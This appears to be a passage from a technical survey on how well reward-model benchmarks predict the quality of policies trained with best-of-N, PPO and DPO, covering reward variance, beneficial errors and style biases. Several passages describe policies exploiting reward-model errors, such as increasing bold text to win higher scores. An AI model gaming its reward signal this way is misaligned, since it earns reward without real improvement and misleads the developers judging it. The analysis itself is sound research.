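A copy's accuracy on RewardBench correlated with this share at 0.75 for best-of-N sampling and 0.64 for PPO. Copies with similar accuracy still produced quite different policies. Accuracy within a category predicted best-of-N results in the same category fairly well, but not PPO results. For maths under PPO, the rank correlation was only 0.15. Accuracy on Chat also predicted chat results less well than accuracy on Chat Hard did, with correlations of 0.53 against 0.68 for best-of-N and 0.35 against 0.50 for PPO.

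The test pairs that predicted best also depended on the method. For best-of-N, they paired a middling chosen answer with a poor rejected one, while for PPO they paired a very good chosen answer with a middling rejected one. Wen and colleagues explain that PPO changes the policy more, so the reward model ends up having to distinguish good answers from very good ones. Testing more answers per prompt also improved the predictions, even when the total number of answers stayed the same.

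These correlations may be too optimistic for reward models with a format bias. Randomly reversing labels mostly adds errors with no common direction, while a preference for bold text consistently raises the scores of answers that use it. Suppose two reward models each misrank 10 percent of pairs, one at random and the other whenever the worse answer is in bold. They have the same accuracy, but a policy can exploit the second by using more bold text.

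### The spread of the scores

Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Razin and colleagues proved that a small spread of rewards slows training, and tested this on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. They treated ArmoRM's scores as the true quality of an answer and trained five reward models to imitate its rankings. The training pairs came from the policy's own answers, from UltraFeedback, or from a mixture. For a sixth reward model, they kept ArmoRM's rankings but moved the scores closer together.

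| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half and half | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect rankings, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward model improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate ones. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true quality correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.40 with accuracy averaged over both sets of answers. The negative correlation is largely due to the inclusion of a reward model built to be accurate but to improve the policy slowly, and Razin and colleagues note that the relationship can change with the reward models chosen. An average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor of the gain, with a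 correlation of 0.94.

Accuracy matters more as training continues. With the less accurate reward models, true quality levelled off sooner and could then fall as the policy exploited their errors. High variance alone isn't enough either. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the largest variance produced the largest gains in its own reward, but not in true quality, because it was inaccurate.

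For best-of-N sampling, by contrast, Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. This helps explain why Malik and colleagues found that benchmark scores predicted best-of-16 results much better than PPO results.

Variance also depends on the policy. Suppose a reward model gives a high score to answer A and the same low score to everything else, including an equally good answer B. It can teach a policy that sometimes writes A, but a policy that writes only B and worse answers gets the same reward each time and learns nothing. A second reward model that favours B would have the opposite strengths. In the experiment with public reward models, the best one varied with the policy. Differences in variance could explain why Llama-based reward models worked badly for the Tülu policy, but Malik and colleagues didn't measure variance.

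If much of the variation in a reward model's scores comes from length, removing the length preference also makes the scores vary much less. The corrected model could be more accurate and still train a policy more slowly, at least until the developer rescales the rewards.

### When a wrong reward does no harm

Accuracy counts all errors equally, but some of them barely affect training and a few can speed it up. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, studied this in a simplified model of reinforcement learning. In its simplest version, training changes the logit of answer y (the number that determines its probability) at the rate

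π(y) × (r(y) − V),

where π(y) is the current probability of the answer, r(y) is its reward and V is the policy's average reward.

Suppose a policy gives a poor answer 70 percent of the time, a mediocre one 29 percent and an excellent one 1 percent, with rewards of 0, 0.6 and 1. The average reward is 0.184. The mediocre answer's logit then rises at a rate of 0.121 and the excellent answer's at 0.008, so training first moves the policy towards the mediocre answer. Shang and colleagues prove that the policy can stay there arbitrarily long.

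If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer a reward of 0, only the excellent answer's logit rises. This reward model no longer distinguishes mediocre answers from poor ones, which would lower its accuracy on a benchmark, but the resulting update to this policy is better.

According to the same analysis, errors on answers the policy almost never gives have little effect early in training, but this guarantee weakens exponentially with training time. The Llama model that Zhang and colleagues started from used bold in only 0.4 percent of answers, but PPO with a reward model that preferred bold text raised that share to 22.7 percent. A benchmark that tests only the starting policy's typical answers could miss a bias that matters later.

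Shang and colleagues used the theory to develop versions of accuracy that account for how much harm each misranking does. Across several datasets and with Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, these usually predicted the trained policy's performance better than ordinary accuracy did, though their correlation with performance could still be weak.

### Debiased reward models and style-controlled votes

PPE includes one reward model trained to reduce bias, OffsetBias-RM. The policy trained with it had a style-controlled Arena score of 1197, compared with 1177 for the starting model, and the margins of error don't overlap. So a partly debiased reward model can produce a policy that people prefer for reasons other than length and markdown. But Frick and colleagues didn't train a policy with FsfairX, the reward model OffsetBias-RM was built from, so the gain can't be attributed to the debiasing.

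Five of the reward models in PPE also have published RM-Bench scores, which allows a rough check on whether reward models that resist style bias produce better policies.

| Reward model | RM-Bench Hard | Policy's Arena score | Policy's score with style control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 56.1 | 1172 | 1170 |
| InternLM2-20B-reward | 50.7 | 1173 | 1170 |
| OffsetBias-RM-Llama-3-8B | 50.2 | 1200 | 1197 |
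| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6 | 1176 | 1171 |
| InternLM2-7B-reward | 45.1 | 1204 | 1201 |

Nemotron has the highest Hard accuracy, but its policy is tied for the lowest style-controlled score. InternLM2-7B has the lowest Hard accuracy and the best policy. Five reward models are too few to establish that the relationship is negative, but these results don't suggest that choosing by Hard accuracy would have produced a better policy.

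This doesn't contradict the link that Liu and colleagues found, because they measured how much a policy depends on style, not how good it is. Style control lowered the Nemotron policy's score by 2 points and the Skywork policy's by 5, which is consistent with their result, though the differences are very small.

Huang and colleagues also raised length-controlled win rates by using corrected rewards for DPO, but the judge was GPT-4 Turbo. A more direct test would be to train two copies of the same policy, one with the original reward model and one with the debiased version, then compare them using human votes with style control.
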